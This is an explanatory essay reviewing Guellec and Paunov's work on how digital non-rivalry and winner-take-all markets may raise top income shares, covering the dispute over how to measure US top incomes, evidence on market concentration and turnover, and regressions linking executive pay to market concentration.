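# Guellec and Paunov on digital innovation, winner-take-all markets and the distribution of income

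## The paper and the rise in top incomes it sets out to explain

Since about 1980, the highest-earning 1% have taken a growing share of national income in many rich countries, above all in the United States. Economists disagree about the causes and size of the rise. In *Digital Innovation and the Distribution of Income* (2017), Guellec and Paunov trace part of it to digital innovation, meaning new products and processes based on or embodied in software code and data, inside and outside the IT industry. Because a digital product can serve any number of users at almost no extra cost, one seller can supply a whole market, and the best offer captures most or all of the sales even if it is only slightly better. The winner can charge well above cost but may lose the market to a slightly better rival, so investors want a higher return for the risk. The profits go mainly to investors and top managers,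 who were already near the top of the income distribution, and little reaches the average worker.

Marginal cost is the cost of producing or delivering one more unit. For a textbook, it is a few dollars for another printed copy and close to nothing for another download. A market rent is the income from a resource beyond the minimum its owner would accept for putting it to use. If investors would have financed a program for a return of 8% a year and it earns them 20%, the extra 12 percentage points are rent. Guellec and Paunov think innovators need some rent to recover their costs, and they object only to rent beyond that. The top 1% share is the part of national income that goes to the highest-earning 1% of people. In a country of 100 adults who earn $10 million in total, the share is 20% if the best-paid adult earns $2 million.

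### The authors and the three versions

In 2017 Dominique Guellec and Caroline Paunov were both economists at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. Paunov's World Bank profile describes her as an applied econometrician who heads the secretariat of the OECD's working party on innovation and technology policy, and who previously worked on innovation for inclusive growth and on patent systems in emerging economies. Guellec later became scientific adviser at the Observatory of Science and Technology in Paris. They came to inequality from innovation policy, and they rely on other people's research for their income figures.

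Guellec and Paunov wrote the paper for a conference on measuring innovation, held on 10 and 11 March 2017 by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. The conference draft, *Digital Innovation and the Distribution of Income* (2017), is dated 23 February and lists Paunov first. In November the NBER circulated a revised version, with Guellec listed first, as a working paper, a format that involves no peer review. By then they had coined the term "digital non-rivalry" for the near-zero cost of copying and given it its own section.

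The last version, Guellec's *Digital Innovation and the Distribution of Income* (2021), is a chapter in an NBER volume from the University of Chicago Press. Guellec is the only named author. The NBER's web page dates the chapter 2020, but the PDF gives April 2021 as the publication date. In a note on the first page, Guellec says that Paunov co-wrote the working paper, which "captures most of the research and ideas presented in this chapter". He doesn't explain the change in authorship. The chapter also omits the working paper's policy section, which favoured stronger competition over taxing rents after the fact, and its abstract omits the two closing sentences on the same subject.

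### Market structure instead of jobs

Economists who link computers to inequality usually start with jobs. Software that does routine work lowers the demand for clerks, but it also makes engineers more productive and raises their pay, so inequality follows differences in skill. Guellec and Paunov accept this account and add effects that work through market structure. In their view, software could raise the top 1% share of income without changing any jobs, provided it turned a market of forty middling firms into one with a single very profitable firm whose shares belong mostly to rich people. They thought economists had neglected this possibility, even though market rents had grown and much of the recent growth in top incomes came from returns on capital, which the skill account does little to explain.

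Guellec and Paunov also accept globalisation, the growth of finance, technologies that displace unskilled labour, and weaker trade unions as causes. In their introduction they claim only that the rise in top incomes "partly" results from digital non-rivalry. In the 2021 chapter Guellec adds that digitalisation has itself enabled or driven globalisation, the growth of finance and technical change that favours the skilled, which leaves only the decline of the unions as a separate cause. This is plausible, since modern trading floors and global supply chains depend on computers. But it makes the thesis harder to test, because evidence for globalisation as a cause no longer counts clearly against digital innovation.

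### Patents, research spending and the top 1%

The first piece of evidence is a chart of 13 OECD countries from 1987 to 2009. It plots the top 1%'s average share of income, weighted by the size of each economy, alongside applications per million inhabitants under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor seek protection in many countries with one filing. Both rise slowly at first and faster from the mid-1990s, with patents in information and communications technology rising fastest.

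This is weak evidence, and Guellec and Paunov claim only that the two trends coincide. Almost anything that grew quickly in the 1990s would have shown a similar pattern. The United States dominates the income line because of the weighting, and applications under the treaty can rise just because firms switch to it from national filing.

A comparison across countries is more informative, but it supports the thesis less well. For 20 countries, Guellec and Paunov plot the change in the top 1% share between 1981 and 2010 against business spending on research and development (R&D) as a share of GDP in 2010. In the United States, Norway, the United Kingdom and Australia, the top share rose a good deal relative to R&D. In Denmark, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, businesses spent heavily on R&D, but the top share rose only modestly. In the February draft, Guellec and Paunov noted that the rise in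 this second group was larger than in countries where businesses spent less on R&D, such as Spain and the Netherlands, but not significantly so. They removed this remark from the later versions.

Guellec and Paunov call the picture "mixed" and suggest that national policies, industrial structure and the degree of engagement in digital innovation may explain it. The last suggestion is plausible, because business R&D is a poor proxy for digital innovation. Swiss drug companies and German carmakers, for example, spend a great deal on research that has little to do with software. Still, firms in Denmark and Japan had access to much the same software as firms in the United States. If top income shares there rose by much less, digital innovation alone cannot explain the American increase, and national institutions most likely contributed too.

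### Twenty-seven times what?

All three versions open by reporting that the top 1% of Americans earned on average 27 times as much as the bottom 1% in 1980 (the two 2017 texts have "1980s") and 81 times as much in 2014. The bottom 1% is the wrong comparison group. The figures come from a 2016 study by the economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Economic growth in the United States* gives the same two ratios for the top 1% against the bottom 50% of adults.

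In 2014 the top 1% had 20.2% of national income and the bottom half had 12.5%, or 0.25% for each 1% of the population. Dividing 20.2 by 0.25 gives 81, so the top 1% had 81 times the average income of the bottom half. For the printed sentence to be true, the poorest 1% would need a quarter of the average national income, as much as the bottom half has on average. The error does little harm to the argument, which depends on the top 1% share. In the same estimates, that share nearly doubled from 10.7% in 1980.

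### How far did top shares rise?

Before the working paper came out, Gerald Auten of the US Treasury and David Splinter of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation were already disputing whether the top 1% share had really doubled. In a July 2017 draft of *Income Inequality in the United States*, they found that the share had risen since 1960 by only a third as much as in unadjusted tax returns. In *Top 1 Percent Income Shares* (2019), they compared three estimates for 2014: 21.5% in an older series by Piketty and Saez, 16.7% from the Congressional Budget Office and 13.1% by their own method. Guellec's 2021 chapter nonetheless opens with the 2016 figures.

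Auten and Splinter present the full version of the challenge in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Piketty, Saez and Zucman give the most recent answer in a comment dated 19 August 2026, also titled *Income Inequality in the United States*. The two groups' estimates of the top 1% share compare as follows.

| | Before tax, 1979 | Before tax, 2019 | Rise before tax | Rise after tax and transfers |
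|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piketty and colleagues | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Auten and Splinter | 9.4% | 13.8% | 4.4 points | 1.4 points |

The Congressional Budget Office, which uses its own definition of income, lies between them before tax, with a rise from 9% to 16%.

Nobody disputes that the income people report on tax returns has become far more concentrated. By Piketty and colleagues' count the top 1% received 7.4% of it in 1979 and 17.2% in 2019. But in 2019 that income, leaving out capital gains, made up only 58% of national income. Each team has to assign the other 42% to households by assumption, and most of the quarrel is about those assumptions. Suppose that observed income totals Y, that a further component totals S, and that a fraction σ of the component goes to the top 1%, once everyone has a new rank that takes it into account. Then:

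new top share = old top share × Y/(Y + S) + σ × S/(Y + S)

Adding the component raises the top share only if σ is larger than the old share.

The largest item shows how much can depend on σ. American tax law lets partnerships write off buildings and equipment faster than they wear out, and in 2019 this kept $411 billion of partnership income, 2.2% of national income, off tax returns. Piketty and colleagues assign this income to people who report partnership profits or losses, so 65% goes to the top 1%. Auten and Splinter pool it with the corresponding item for sole proprietorships (one-owner businesses) and distribute the pool according to the write-offs visible on individual returns. Only 5% of those write-offs come from partnerships, and the top 1% ends up with 11%. The 54-point gap, applied to 2.2% of national income, changes the top 1% share by 1.2 points.

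Piketty and colleagues have the better case on this item. The income belongs to partnerships, so assigning most of it to the self-employed is odd. Piketty and colleagues also tried several other ways of dividing it among partners, pension funds and other owners, and the top 1% never received less than 55% of it.

Auten and Splinter also make good points, but two of the best apply mainly to the older series, which uses tax returns alone. Marriage declined more among people with low and middle incomes than at the top, which increased the number of tax returns and so put more people into the "top 1%" of returns. The tax reform of 1986 cut the top personal rate from 50% to 28%, below the corporate rate, which encouraged owners to move their businesses into legal forms whose profits appear on personal returns. Some of the apparent surge at the top was therefore income that had previously stayed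 in corporations. Piketty and colleagues now count individual adults, splitting couples' income equally, and include retained corporate profits.

Tax evasion has drawn more attention than its effect on the trend deserves. By the 2026 accounting, it explains only 5% of the difference in trend before tax. In December 2023 Piketty, Saez and Zucman's *Comment on Auten and Splinter (2023)* objected that the flat result requires unobserved income to have become much more equal. Splinter replied the next day in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023). He pointed out that many evaders report business losses and look poor on paper, so a method that allocates hidden income in proportion to reported profits gives too much of it to the top. This is a fair criticism of the method. John Iselin and Daniel Reck, in an abstract reproduced on the blog Unassuming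 Economist as *Misreported Income and the Dynamics of Income Inequality*, estimate that misreporting adds between 0.2 and 0.8 points to the rise in the pretax share from 1962 to 2019. Piketty and colleagues' approach adds 0.6 points, which is inside that range, and Auten and Splinter's subtracts 0.3.

As of August 2026 the dispute remains open, though its sources are much better understood. Piketty and colleagues attribute three-quarters of the gap to eight choices. They call some of Auten and Splinter's choices indefensible but accept that people can reasonably disagree about others, such as who should be credited with retained corporate profits. Clarke and Kopczuk, in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality* (2025), don't side with either group, because allocating all of national income requires contestable assumptions.

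Annual shares also leave out movement into and out of the top group. Splinter and Larrimore, in *Income Mobility of the Top One Percent* (2026), followed taxpayers over two decades and found that averaging their incomes over that period lowers the top 1% share of tax-return income by about 15%. They also found that roughly a third of the top 1% leave the group within a year, with no clear trend in that rate since the 1970s. Guellec and Paunov, by contrast, report that turnover at the top has increased.

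The pretax columns matter most for Guellec and Paunov's thesis because people receive rents as pretax income. Even the lower pretax estimate shows a rise of 4.4 points, so there is still an increase to explain despite the flat after-tax result. If Piketty and colleagues were entirely right, that would support the digital explanation less than one might expect, because two-fifths of the disagreement over the pretax trend concerns partnerships and similar private companies, and the partnerships with big write-offs are typically in real estate, oil and gas, or professional sport.

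Retained profits are more relevant to the paper's argument. Auten and Splinter allocate three-quarters of the retained profits on directly held shares according to the dividends people report, but Amazon, Facebook and Alphabet paid no dividends in 2019. Piketty and colleagues estimate that the pretax profits attributable to Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Sergey Brin, Larry Page and the investor Warren Buffett that year were about $16 billion, or about 0.1% of national income. Auten and Splinter's method assigns them almost none of that amount.

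## From digital non-rivalry to winner-take-all markets and risk

The argument that Guellec and Paunov build on cheap copying runs in six steps:

1. Software and data cost a lot to create but almost nothing to copy and deliver.
2. The average cost of a digital product therefore keeps falling as sales grow.
3. Because one seller can supply everybody, a product that is only slightly better can take the whole market.
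4. Digital products are also cheap to launch, so challengers arrive more often and replace existing products faster.
5. A winner therefore earns more than the leading firm in an ordinary market, but can lose everything to the next winner.
6. Investors demand a risk premium, an extra return for bearing risk, and this raises the average return on capital.

Guellec and Paunov's reasoning about costs is sound. They have more trouble showing that large sales lead to large profits, and that the risk of losing a market raises the average return on capital.

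### Copying without a physical carrier

Economists call knowledge non-rival because one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. Guellec and Paunov give the example that two people can discuss the same idea but can't eat the same apple. Until recently, though, most ideas needed a physical carrier. A carmaker, for example, had to build every car that contained a new invention. Computers and the internet removed the need for a carrier, and Guellec and Paunov call the result digital non-rivalry.

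Suppose a program costs $1 million to write and nothing to deliver. Its average cost is $1,000 with 1,000 buyers and $1 with a million. Each doubling of sales halves the average cost, so it doesn't fall "linearly" with sales, although Guellec and Paunov write that it does. Mass production also made cars cheaper, but never cheaper than the cost of the steel and labour in one more car. Most software has no such floor, but AI services do because they use computing power for every answer.

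Outside the IT industry, usually only part of a product is digital and non-rival. In 2015, software occupations made up 32% of jobs at American software publishers, 5.4% at insurance carriers and 3.5% in aerospace manufacturing. An aircraft maker can copy its software for free, but each additional aircraft still costs about as much to build as the previous one.

*Scale without Mass* (Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues, 2007) describes another way software can help firms in physical industries grow. In 2002 the American pharmacy chain CVS found that 17% of prescriptions ran into trouble at the insurance check, which its system performed about an hour before pick-up. CVS moved the check to when customers handed in their prescriptions, so that they could correct a wrong birth date on the spot. It wrote the new routine into its software and had it running in more than 4,000 pharmacies within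 a year. Spreading the better routine through the firm cost very little, although the pills themselves cost as much as before.

Rivals find such routines much harder to copy. In October 2000 the discount retailer Kmart announced a $1.7 billion programme to catch up with Wal-Mart's logistics and computer systems, and in January 2002 it declared bankruptcy.

### Large sales and small profits

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen proposed a theory of superstars to explain why a few performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. Its two main premises are that audiences regard a lesser performer as a poor substitute for a better one, and that technology lets the best performer reach a much larger audience with little extra effort. A listener who can buy a recording of the best tenor has little reason to buy one of the tenth best, so small differences in talent produce large differences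 in income.

Guellec and Paunov apply the theory to products. If distribution is free and a firm can expand immediately, nobody has to settle for the second-best program, and the market works like a tournament.

But a firm can win almost all the sales and still earn little. Suppose every buyer values the leading program at $52 and the runner-up at $50, and neither costs anything to copy. The runner-up's seller would rather sell at $1 than not sell at all. If it cuts its price towards zero, the leader can charge only about $2. The leader could charge more if its rival left the market, but a high price would then attract a new challenger. Guellec and Paunov argue that entry has become cheap.

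Guellec and Paunov answer that digital firms compete through innovation instead of price, so a successful new product takes over the market whatever price the incumbent charges. This holds for a radical innovation. If the new program is worth $200 to a user and the old one $50, the newcomer can charge up to $150 even when the old one is free. But their account of risk relies on products that are only slightly better, and a slight advantage brings in a large profit only if something stops customers from switching.

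### How incumbents defend themselves

Guellec and Paunov describe several such obstacles. One is network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Someone whose friends are all on one social network gains little by joining a better one alone, particularly if they can't take their contacts and photographs with them. Large firms also promote technical standards that raise the cost of entry. They keep their data from competitors, use it to improve their services, and so attract more users, who supply more data.

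Incumbents can also buy their challengers, as Google did with YouTube and Facebook did with Instagram and WhatsApp. Guellec and Paunov think established firms take over most successful start-ups, in biotechnology as well as in software. They see a benefit too, because a large firm can bring a small firm's invention to many more people. The 2017 working paper quotes a warning from the French and German competition authorities that such purchases may stifle competition, but the 2021 chapter omits it.

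Guellec and Paunov argue that markets can be both more concentrated and less stable. For example, one firm might have 90% of sales in any given year, but a different firm might hold that position every five years. They expect newcomers to do best when the basic technology changes, as when the personal computer replaced the mainframe, and incumbents to do best when the technology is stable.

The defences that protect a winner's rents also protect its investors. A firm that controls the data and can buy its challengers is unlikely to lose everything suddenly. Guellec and Paunov acknowledge that these defences reduce an incumbent's risk, but they don't work out how much risk remains or whether it is enough to support a higher average return on capital.

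### The model in the appendix

The only formal model in the paper is about when to release a product. A firm spends R on research and F on setting up production and marketing. It then pays d for each unit and sells V units at price p. It makes a profit if

V > (R + F)/(p − d)

The firm can also divide the innovation into two smaller releases. Its research bill stays the same, but it pays F twice. Because it reaches the market earlier, it takes V′ extra sales from competitors. Two releases are more profitable than one if

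F < (p − d)V′

The paper gives no numerical example. For illustration, take a price of 10, research costs of 2,000 and 100 extra sales from an early release.

| | Physical product | Digital product |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost, F | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cost per unit, d | 4 | 0 |
| Sales needed to break even | 500 | 210 |
| Margin on 100 extra sales | 600 | 1,000 |
| Change in profit from splitting | −400 | +900 |

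Only the digital firm splits its innovation into smaller steps. This plausibly explains why software companies release frequent small updates while carmakers wait for a new model. Guellec and Paunov add that technology as a whole may not advance any faster, since its pace depends on total research effort.

The model can't support the winner-take-all claim, because it has only one firm. The extra sales come from competitors who never respond. If they split their innovations too, the extra sales could disappear, and each firm would pay F twice without selling more. The price is also fixed, so the model leaves out the price war that could eliminate a small advantage.

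By itself, the break-even condition suggests less concentration. At a price of 10, a market of 1,000 sales can support two of the physical producers or four of the digital ones. Lower set-up costs make small markets viable, as the huge number of niche apps suggests.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closer to deriving the result that Guellec and Paunov's argument needs. In their model, two firms each have a branch in many cities, and in each city the branch with lower costs takes all the customers. If the firms can't copy routines between branches, each wins some cities. With perfect copying, the firm with the best routine wins them all. Both firms keep inventing new routines, so the leader then has an even chance of losing every city in the next period. Concentration and turnover rise together, provided IT use is already high enough. But the winner has to price just below its rival's cost,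 so its margin is still small if its cost advantage is small.

### Evidence on concentration

Guellec and Paunov report that the top four firms had 34% of sales in American business-to-business electronic markets in 2012, compared with 5.6% for the top four in wholesaling as a whole. This comparison is very weak evidence, because electronic markets are one narrow branch of wholesaling, and a narrow industry will usually look more concentrated than a broad one. The four largest cheese wholesalers presumably sell a much bigger share of the cheese than the four largest wholesalers sell of everything. A fair test would compare electronic markets with other narrow branches. A market in which the top four firms have 34% of sales is also far from winner-take-all.

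Brynjolfsson and colleagues' comparison of industries is better. They followed listed American firms in 61 industries from 1987 to 2004 and measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and an industry of ten equal firms scores 0.1. After 1996 the index grew about three to five percentage points a year faster than before, across industries generally.

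The evidence for a link with IT is weaker. Over the whole period, IT-intensive industries did not become concentrated any faster than others. Their concentration accelerated significantly more after 1996 only when Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave more weight to industries with more employees. Even with that weighting, IT-intensive industries were catching up with the growth rate elsewhere. For each unit of IT intensity, concentration grew 1.9 points a year more slowly before 1996 and just 0.2 points a year faster afterwards. Guellec and Paunov reproduce a chart of the change, with data to 2006, but don't mention how much the result depends on the method.

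Shane Greenstein, an economist then at Northwestern University, raised further doubts about the study in *Comments on Brynjolfsson, McAfee, Sorell, Zhu*. He pointed out that it covered only listed firms and had no direct measure of how firms copied their routines. Consultants, software vendors and employees who change jobs also carry good ideas from one firm to another. He suspected that firms were trying many uncertain projects with the new commercial web, and that some turned out much better than others.

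Much stronger evidence has appeared since. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues used US Census data on about 5,000 firms and found that more investment in IT went with higher sales and greater market concentration. The effect on employment was smaller and less clear. They concluded that the relationship is causal, using statistical methods designed to separate cause from correlation. In the first version, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang (2023) called IT one of the main forces behind rising concentration. In a 2025 presentation, *IT, Firm Size, and Concentration*, the team added that concentration grew fast in retailing, wholesaling, services and finance, which also had the fastest growth in IT spending.

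This is good evidence for a link between computers and large firms, but weaker evidence for winner-take-all markets. In the newer study's theory, several competitors choose how much to sell, and IT lowers their costs by helping them copy their best routines. A more efficient firm gains market share, but its rivals can stay in business.

Corporate concentration in the United States was rising for decades before software could have mattered much, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to digital innovation. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), found that the largest 1% of American corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in the 2010s. The increase was strongest in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retailing and wholesaling afterward. Its timing across industries matches investment in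 research and IT, which fits an explanation based on economies of scale. The share of income going to the top 1% of people fell between the 1930s and the 1970s, so concentrated industries don't automatically produce concentrated incomes.

Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. According to ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, the top four firms' average national share of American retail industries rose from 30% in the 1990s to above 40% in the 2010s. But Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021), found that concentration fell in local markets between 1990 and 2014 while it rose nationally. When a leading national firm opens a branch in a town, it often adds a competitor there. National or global shares are the relevant measure for a search engine, but grocery and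 pharmacy shoppers mostly care about the shops they can reach, so a national chain with good software may have less power over prices than its size suggests.

### Evidence on turnover

Sales rankings became less stable in the 1990s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted how many places the average listed firm moved each year in its industry's sales ranking. After 1996 this number rose by about one place, and by more in IT-intensive industries. This result is more robust than the one on concentration, and Greenstein found it intriguing despite his doubts about the cause.

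Guellec and Paunov give an example of how quickly market positions could change. The stockbroker Charles Schwab introduced cheap online trading for all its customers in January 1998, and by December its stock-market value had passed that of the much larger Merrill Lynch. Merrill Lynch then built its own online service, backed by its research staff, and by October 2005 was worth almost four times as much as Schwab.

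In that case an old incumbent won the market back. Guellec and Paunov expect low entry costs to help newcomers, but the wider evidence counts against their argument. Guellec's chapter cites Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues' *The Role of Entrepreneurship in US Job Creation and Economic Dynamism* (2014) only for the point that most entrants soon leave the market. The article's main finding is that the American start-up rate had been falling for decades, and faster after 2000. Young firms' share of employment had fallen by almost 30% in 30 years.

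Perhaps both findings are right, and listed firms overtook one another more often while new firms became rarer. But the sales rankings end in 2004, so they can't show whether the instability lasted. Start-ups also declined in the years when cloud computing and app stores made it cheap to launch a product, so low technical costs evidently weren't enough to produce a general wave of new firms.

Akcigit and Ates, in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023), used a model of competition between leading firms and followers to test several explanations for the decline in dynamism. They attributed most of the decline to slower diffusion of knowledge from leaders to followers. This fits well with what Guellec and Paunov write about data and other barriers, but much less well with their picture of winners who are always about to lose the market to a slightly better product.

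### High returns and the risk premium

The gap in profitability between firms has widened. Guellec and Paunov cite figures on return on invested capital, a firm's operating profit as a percentage of the capital in its business. Among listed American firms outside finance, returns near the top rose from below 30% in the early 1990s to 100% in 2014. The median rose only slightly, and the return at the 25th percentile stayed flat. Two-thirds of the firms whose returns averaged 45% or more between 2010 and 2014 were in health care or IT.

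Some of this reflects accounting, because firms usually record research as a running cost rather than as capital. A company with $100 million of buildings and equipment, $900 million of past research and a yearly profit of $100 million would have a measured return of 100%, but the return would be about 10% if the research counted as capital. As firms shift from machines to software and research, measured returns can rise without any increase in rents. The large share of health-care firms also suggests that drug patents explain part of the pattern.

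Guellec and Paunov argue that investors need higher returns because digital markets are riskier. They point out that American share prices became more volatile in the 1990s and stayed volatile through 2014. Greenstein's criticism of the market values in the earlier study applies here too, because the dot-com bubble distorted share prices in the late 1990s.

There is also a problem in principle, because huge profits at the winning firm are compatible with an ordinary average return for investors and no risk premium. Suppose ten start-ups need $10 million each, and exactly one will win a market worth $110 million. Each start-up is a bad gamble by itself. But an investor who buys all ten pays $100 million and is certain to get $110 million back, a safe 10% return, even though the winner returns 1,000% and the other nine return nothing. If other investors can do the same, competition will push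 that 10% down to the return on any other safe asset.

In standard finance theory, investors earn a premium only for risk that they can't remove by spreading their money. The usual measure is beta, which describes how strongly a share moves with the whole market:

expected return = safe return + beta × (expected market return − safe return)

With a safe return of 2% and an expected market return of 7%, a share with a beta of 1.4 should return 9% and one with a beta of 0.8 should return 6%.

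Guellec and Paunov report that betas for 2008–12 were above 1 in the internet, computer, electrical equipment and biotechnology industries, and below 1 in food processing and tobacco. The higher betas would justify somewhat higher returns on technology shares. But if one search engine replaces another, the winner's shareholders gain much of what the loser's shareholders lose, so the market as a whole may hardly move. High betas could just as well come from customers who cut their technology budgets in recessions. Figures for a single five-year period also can't show that risk has increased.

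Guellec and Paunov mention that many investors diversify, but they don't consider how this affects the risk premium. Their argument is stronger for people who can't diversify, such as founders with most of their wealth in one company, managers paid in its shares, and to some extent venture capitalists. For ordinary shareholders, barriers to competition are a more convincing explanation of persistently high returns than the risk of losing the market.

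## Who receives the rents: investors, executives and workers

Guellec and Paunov expect most of a winning firm's rents to go to its shareholders and top managers. Shareholders are residual claimants, meaning they own whatever is left after the firm has paid everyone else. A programmer's wage depends mainly on what other employers would pay her, so it may not rise when her firm comes to dominate its market. For example, a firm with sales of $100 million might spend $30 million on supplies and $60 million on wages, leaving $10 million for its shareholders. If it can then charge $110 million for the same output, its profit doubles while wages stay the same. The workers' share of value added, which is sales minus supplies, falls from 86% to 75%.

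Top managers benefit from winner-take-all markets because a slightly better decision than a rival's can bring in nearly all the customers. Firms therefore compete harder for the managers they think will make such decisions than they would in a stable market, where a mediocre decision does little damage because market shares change slowly and good and bad decisions average out. Firms also find it difficult to judge a manager's ability and effort, which gives the manager a stronger position in pay negotiations. So they pay managers partly in shares and stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), which give managers part of the profits and let them ask for extra pay to make up for the risk. Such non-wage pay grew from slightly more than half of American executive pay in 1992 to more than three-quarters in 2014.

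Most employees have less bargaining power. Their employer can replace them and judge their work more easily. It can also move them off its payroll and hire temporary staff or contractors. Guellec and Paunov cite research by Goldschmidt and Schmieder on German firms that began outsourcing catering, cleaning, security and logistics in the early 1990s, partly to avoid sharing rents with those workers.

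Some skilled employees get a share of the rents. In Britain, the pay gap between high-skilled and other jobs is wider in larger firms. Guellec and Paunov attribute this to rent sharing, because they see little reason for technology to develop differently in large and small firms. This reasoning is unconvincing and hard to reconcile with their own argument that software favours large firms. A large firm that invests more in IT may also need more skilled people to run it.

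Guellec and Paunov don't discuss who pays the higher prices, which also affects inequality. *Inequality and market concentration, when shareholding is more skewed than consumption* (2019) gives the relevant condition in its title. Suppose customers overpay by $100 million, and the richest tenth of households account for a quarter of spending. If they also own a quarter of the shares, their gain as shareholders equals their loss as customers. If they own 80% of the shares, they still overpay by $25 million but receive $80 million.

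### Profits and top incomes

In the United States, top incomes tend to grow in the same years as company profits. Guellec and Paunov compare annual growth in listed firms' profits with annual growth in pretax incomes from 1992 to 2013. For the top 1%, the correlation is 0.48 with the median firm's profits and 0.51 with average profits. For the middle 40% of earners, the correlations are 0.12 and 0.24.

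Each series has only about 21 growth rates. A conventional 95% confidence interval around 0.48 runs from 0.06 to 0.76, and the one around 0.12 runs from −0.33 to 0.52, so the true difference between the two groups may be much smaller than the estimated one. The correlation for the top 1% also results partly from how income is defined. The income figures come from Piketty, Saez and Zucman, who count companies' retained profits as shareholders' income, and rich people own most of the shares. Higher profits therefore raise top incomes in the data, whether the profits come from software, cheap credit or an economic boom.

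Guellec and Paunov also report regressions from then-unpublished research by Paunov and the economist Maria Bas on listed American firms. A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. The factors here, both from the previous year, are concentration (the share of an industry's sales that goes to its largest 5% of firms) and volatility (how much the stock-market value of its firms fluctuates). The main estimates follow, with standard errors (a measure of their imprecision) in parentheses.

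| Outcome | Concentration | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profits | 0.181 (0.103) | 0.024 (0.018) |
| Executive's total pay | 0.474 (0.165) | 0.103 (0.021) |
| Executive's fixed salary | −0.067 (0.099) | −0.006 (0.012) |

Researchers usually look for significance at the 5% level, which requires an estimate at least about twice its standard error. The estimate for concentration and profits is 1.8 times its standard error, so it is significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for volatility and profits is not significant at either level. Both versions of the text nonetheless present concentration and volatility together as associated with higher profits.

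The profit result is harder to interpret because the regression controls for the firm's revenue and its profit margin, which multiplied together equal profit. If concentration raises profits by letting firms charge more, these controls remove most of that effect, so a weak result is little evidence either way.

The same research compares profits with wages for the minority of firms that report their wage bill. In more volatile industries, profits are significantly higher relative to wages but lower relative to executive pay. This fits the idea that executives do especially well in risky markets. Concentration has no significant effect on either ratio, although the rent-sharing argument implies it should raise profits relative to wages.

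### Executive pay in concentrated markets

The results for executive pay are much stronger. They cover 7,812 executives at 1,106 listed American firms between 1992 and 2013. The regressions use fixed effects for each pairing of executive and firm, so they compare the same person in the same firm in different years. This rules out the explanation that concentrated industries employ people who would earn more anywhere. Assuming that pay is measured in logarithms, as profits are, and concentration on a scale from 0 to 1, a rise of 10 percentage points in the leading firms' share of sales is associated with about 5% more pay. The coefficient on concentration is 0.650 for chief executives and a statistically insignificant 0.335 for other executives.

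Fixed salaries show no such relationship, so the extra money comes through bonuses, shares and options. Guellec and Paunov take this as a sign that executives are compensated for risk. The volatility result could also reflect how options are valued. Analysts usually use a formula that gives a stock option a higher value when the share is more volatile. If the pay figures include options valued this way, volatility raises measured pay even when the firm grants the same number of options.

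Guellec and Paunov have a better argument that executive pay reflects rents rather than a general rise in the price of talent. Executives can take their skills to another industry, but not their firm's rents. If demand for talent explained the pattern, pay should depend on conditions in the wider industry as well as in the executive's own narrow industry. Wider industry conditions do have a significant effect when considered alone, but not once the regression includes the narrow industry.

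None of these regressions measures digital innovation, and more than a quarter of the observations come from banks, insurers and other financial firms, where high pay has other plausible causes. A separate comparison covers technology industries. IT-related services had 21.4% of the best-paid 1% of executives and 9.8% of sales in the 1990s, and 24.1% and 11.3% in 2000–2014, so the ratio of the two shares hardly changed. In IT-related manufacturing, the ratio rose from about 1.2 to 1.6.

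Part of this research was later published in a journal as *Do US top executives benefit from market concentration?* (Bas and Paunov, 2023). It confirms that executives earn more in concentrated markets, especially the best-paid and most experienced chief executives. Investors also get higher returns, but the average worker's wage doesn't rise. The link between concentration and pay is stronger in industries that use IT or research intensively. This is the closest the research comes to supporting the digital thesis, though the link could hold even if mergers or weak competition policy had caused the concentration.

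The unpublished paper was titled *Market concentration, volatility and executive pay*, but neither the title nor the abstract of the article mentions volatility. This doesn't show that the earlier estimates failed, but the findings Bas and Paunov chose to summarise all concern concentration and do not support the argument about risk.

Guellec and Paunov find that large firms pay executives more than small firms do, but relatively less in more concentrated markets. This fits poorly with the winner-take-all account. If the extra pay came from the winner's rents, one would expect the largest firms in the most concentrated markets to pay the biggest premium.

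The quality of a firm's governance doesn't seem to affect the premium either. By contrast, *Globalization and Executive Compensation* (Keller and Olney, 2020) found that unexpected export growth, which managers had done nothing to bring about, raised executive pay. The increase came mainly in discretionary pay to powerful executives at poorly governed firms. Weak boards and global sales therefore seem to explain at least some of the rise in executive pay, even without a winner-take-all market.

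### How much of managers' pay comes from market power?

In *Manager Pay Inequality and Market Power* (*Review of Economic Studies*, manuscript posted April 2026), Bao, De Loecker and Eeckhout attribute about half of the rise in average manager pay since 1994 to market power. They estimate a model of the whole economy because firm size, market power and pay all influence one another, and a simple correlation can't separate their effects.

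Their measure of market power is the markup, the price divided by marginal cost. In the model a few firms compete in each market, and a firm's markup depends on its share of sales, s:

markup = 1 / [1 − s/θ − (1 − s)/η]

Here η describes how readily customers switch between firms in the same market, and θ how readily they switch to another market. With Bao and colleagues' values of η = 5.75 and θ = 1.2, a firm with 10% of its market charges 1.3 times its marginal cost, and a firm with 50% charges twice.

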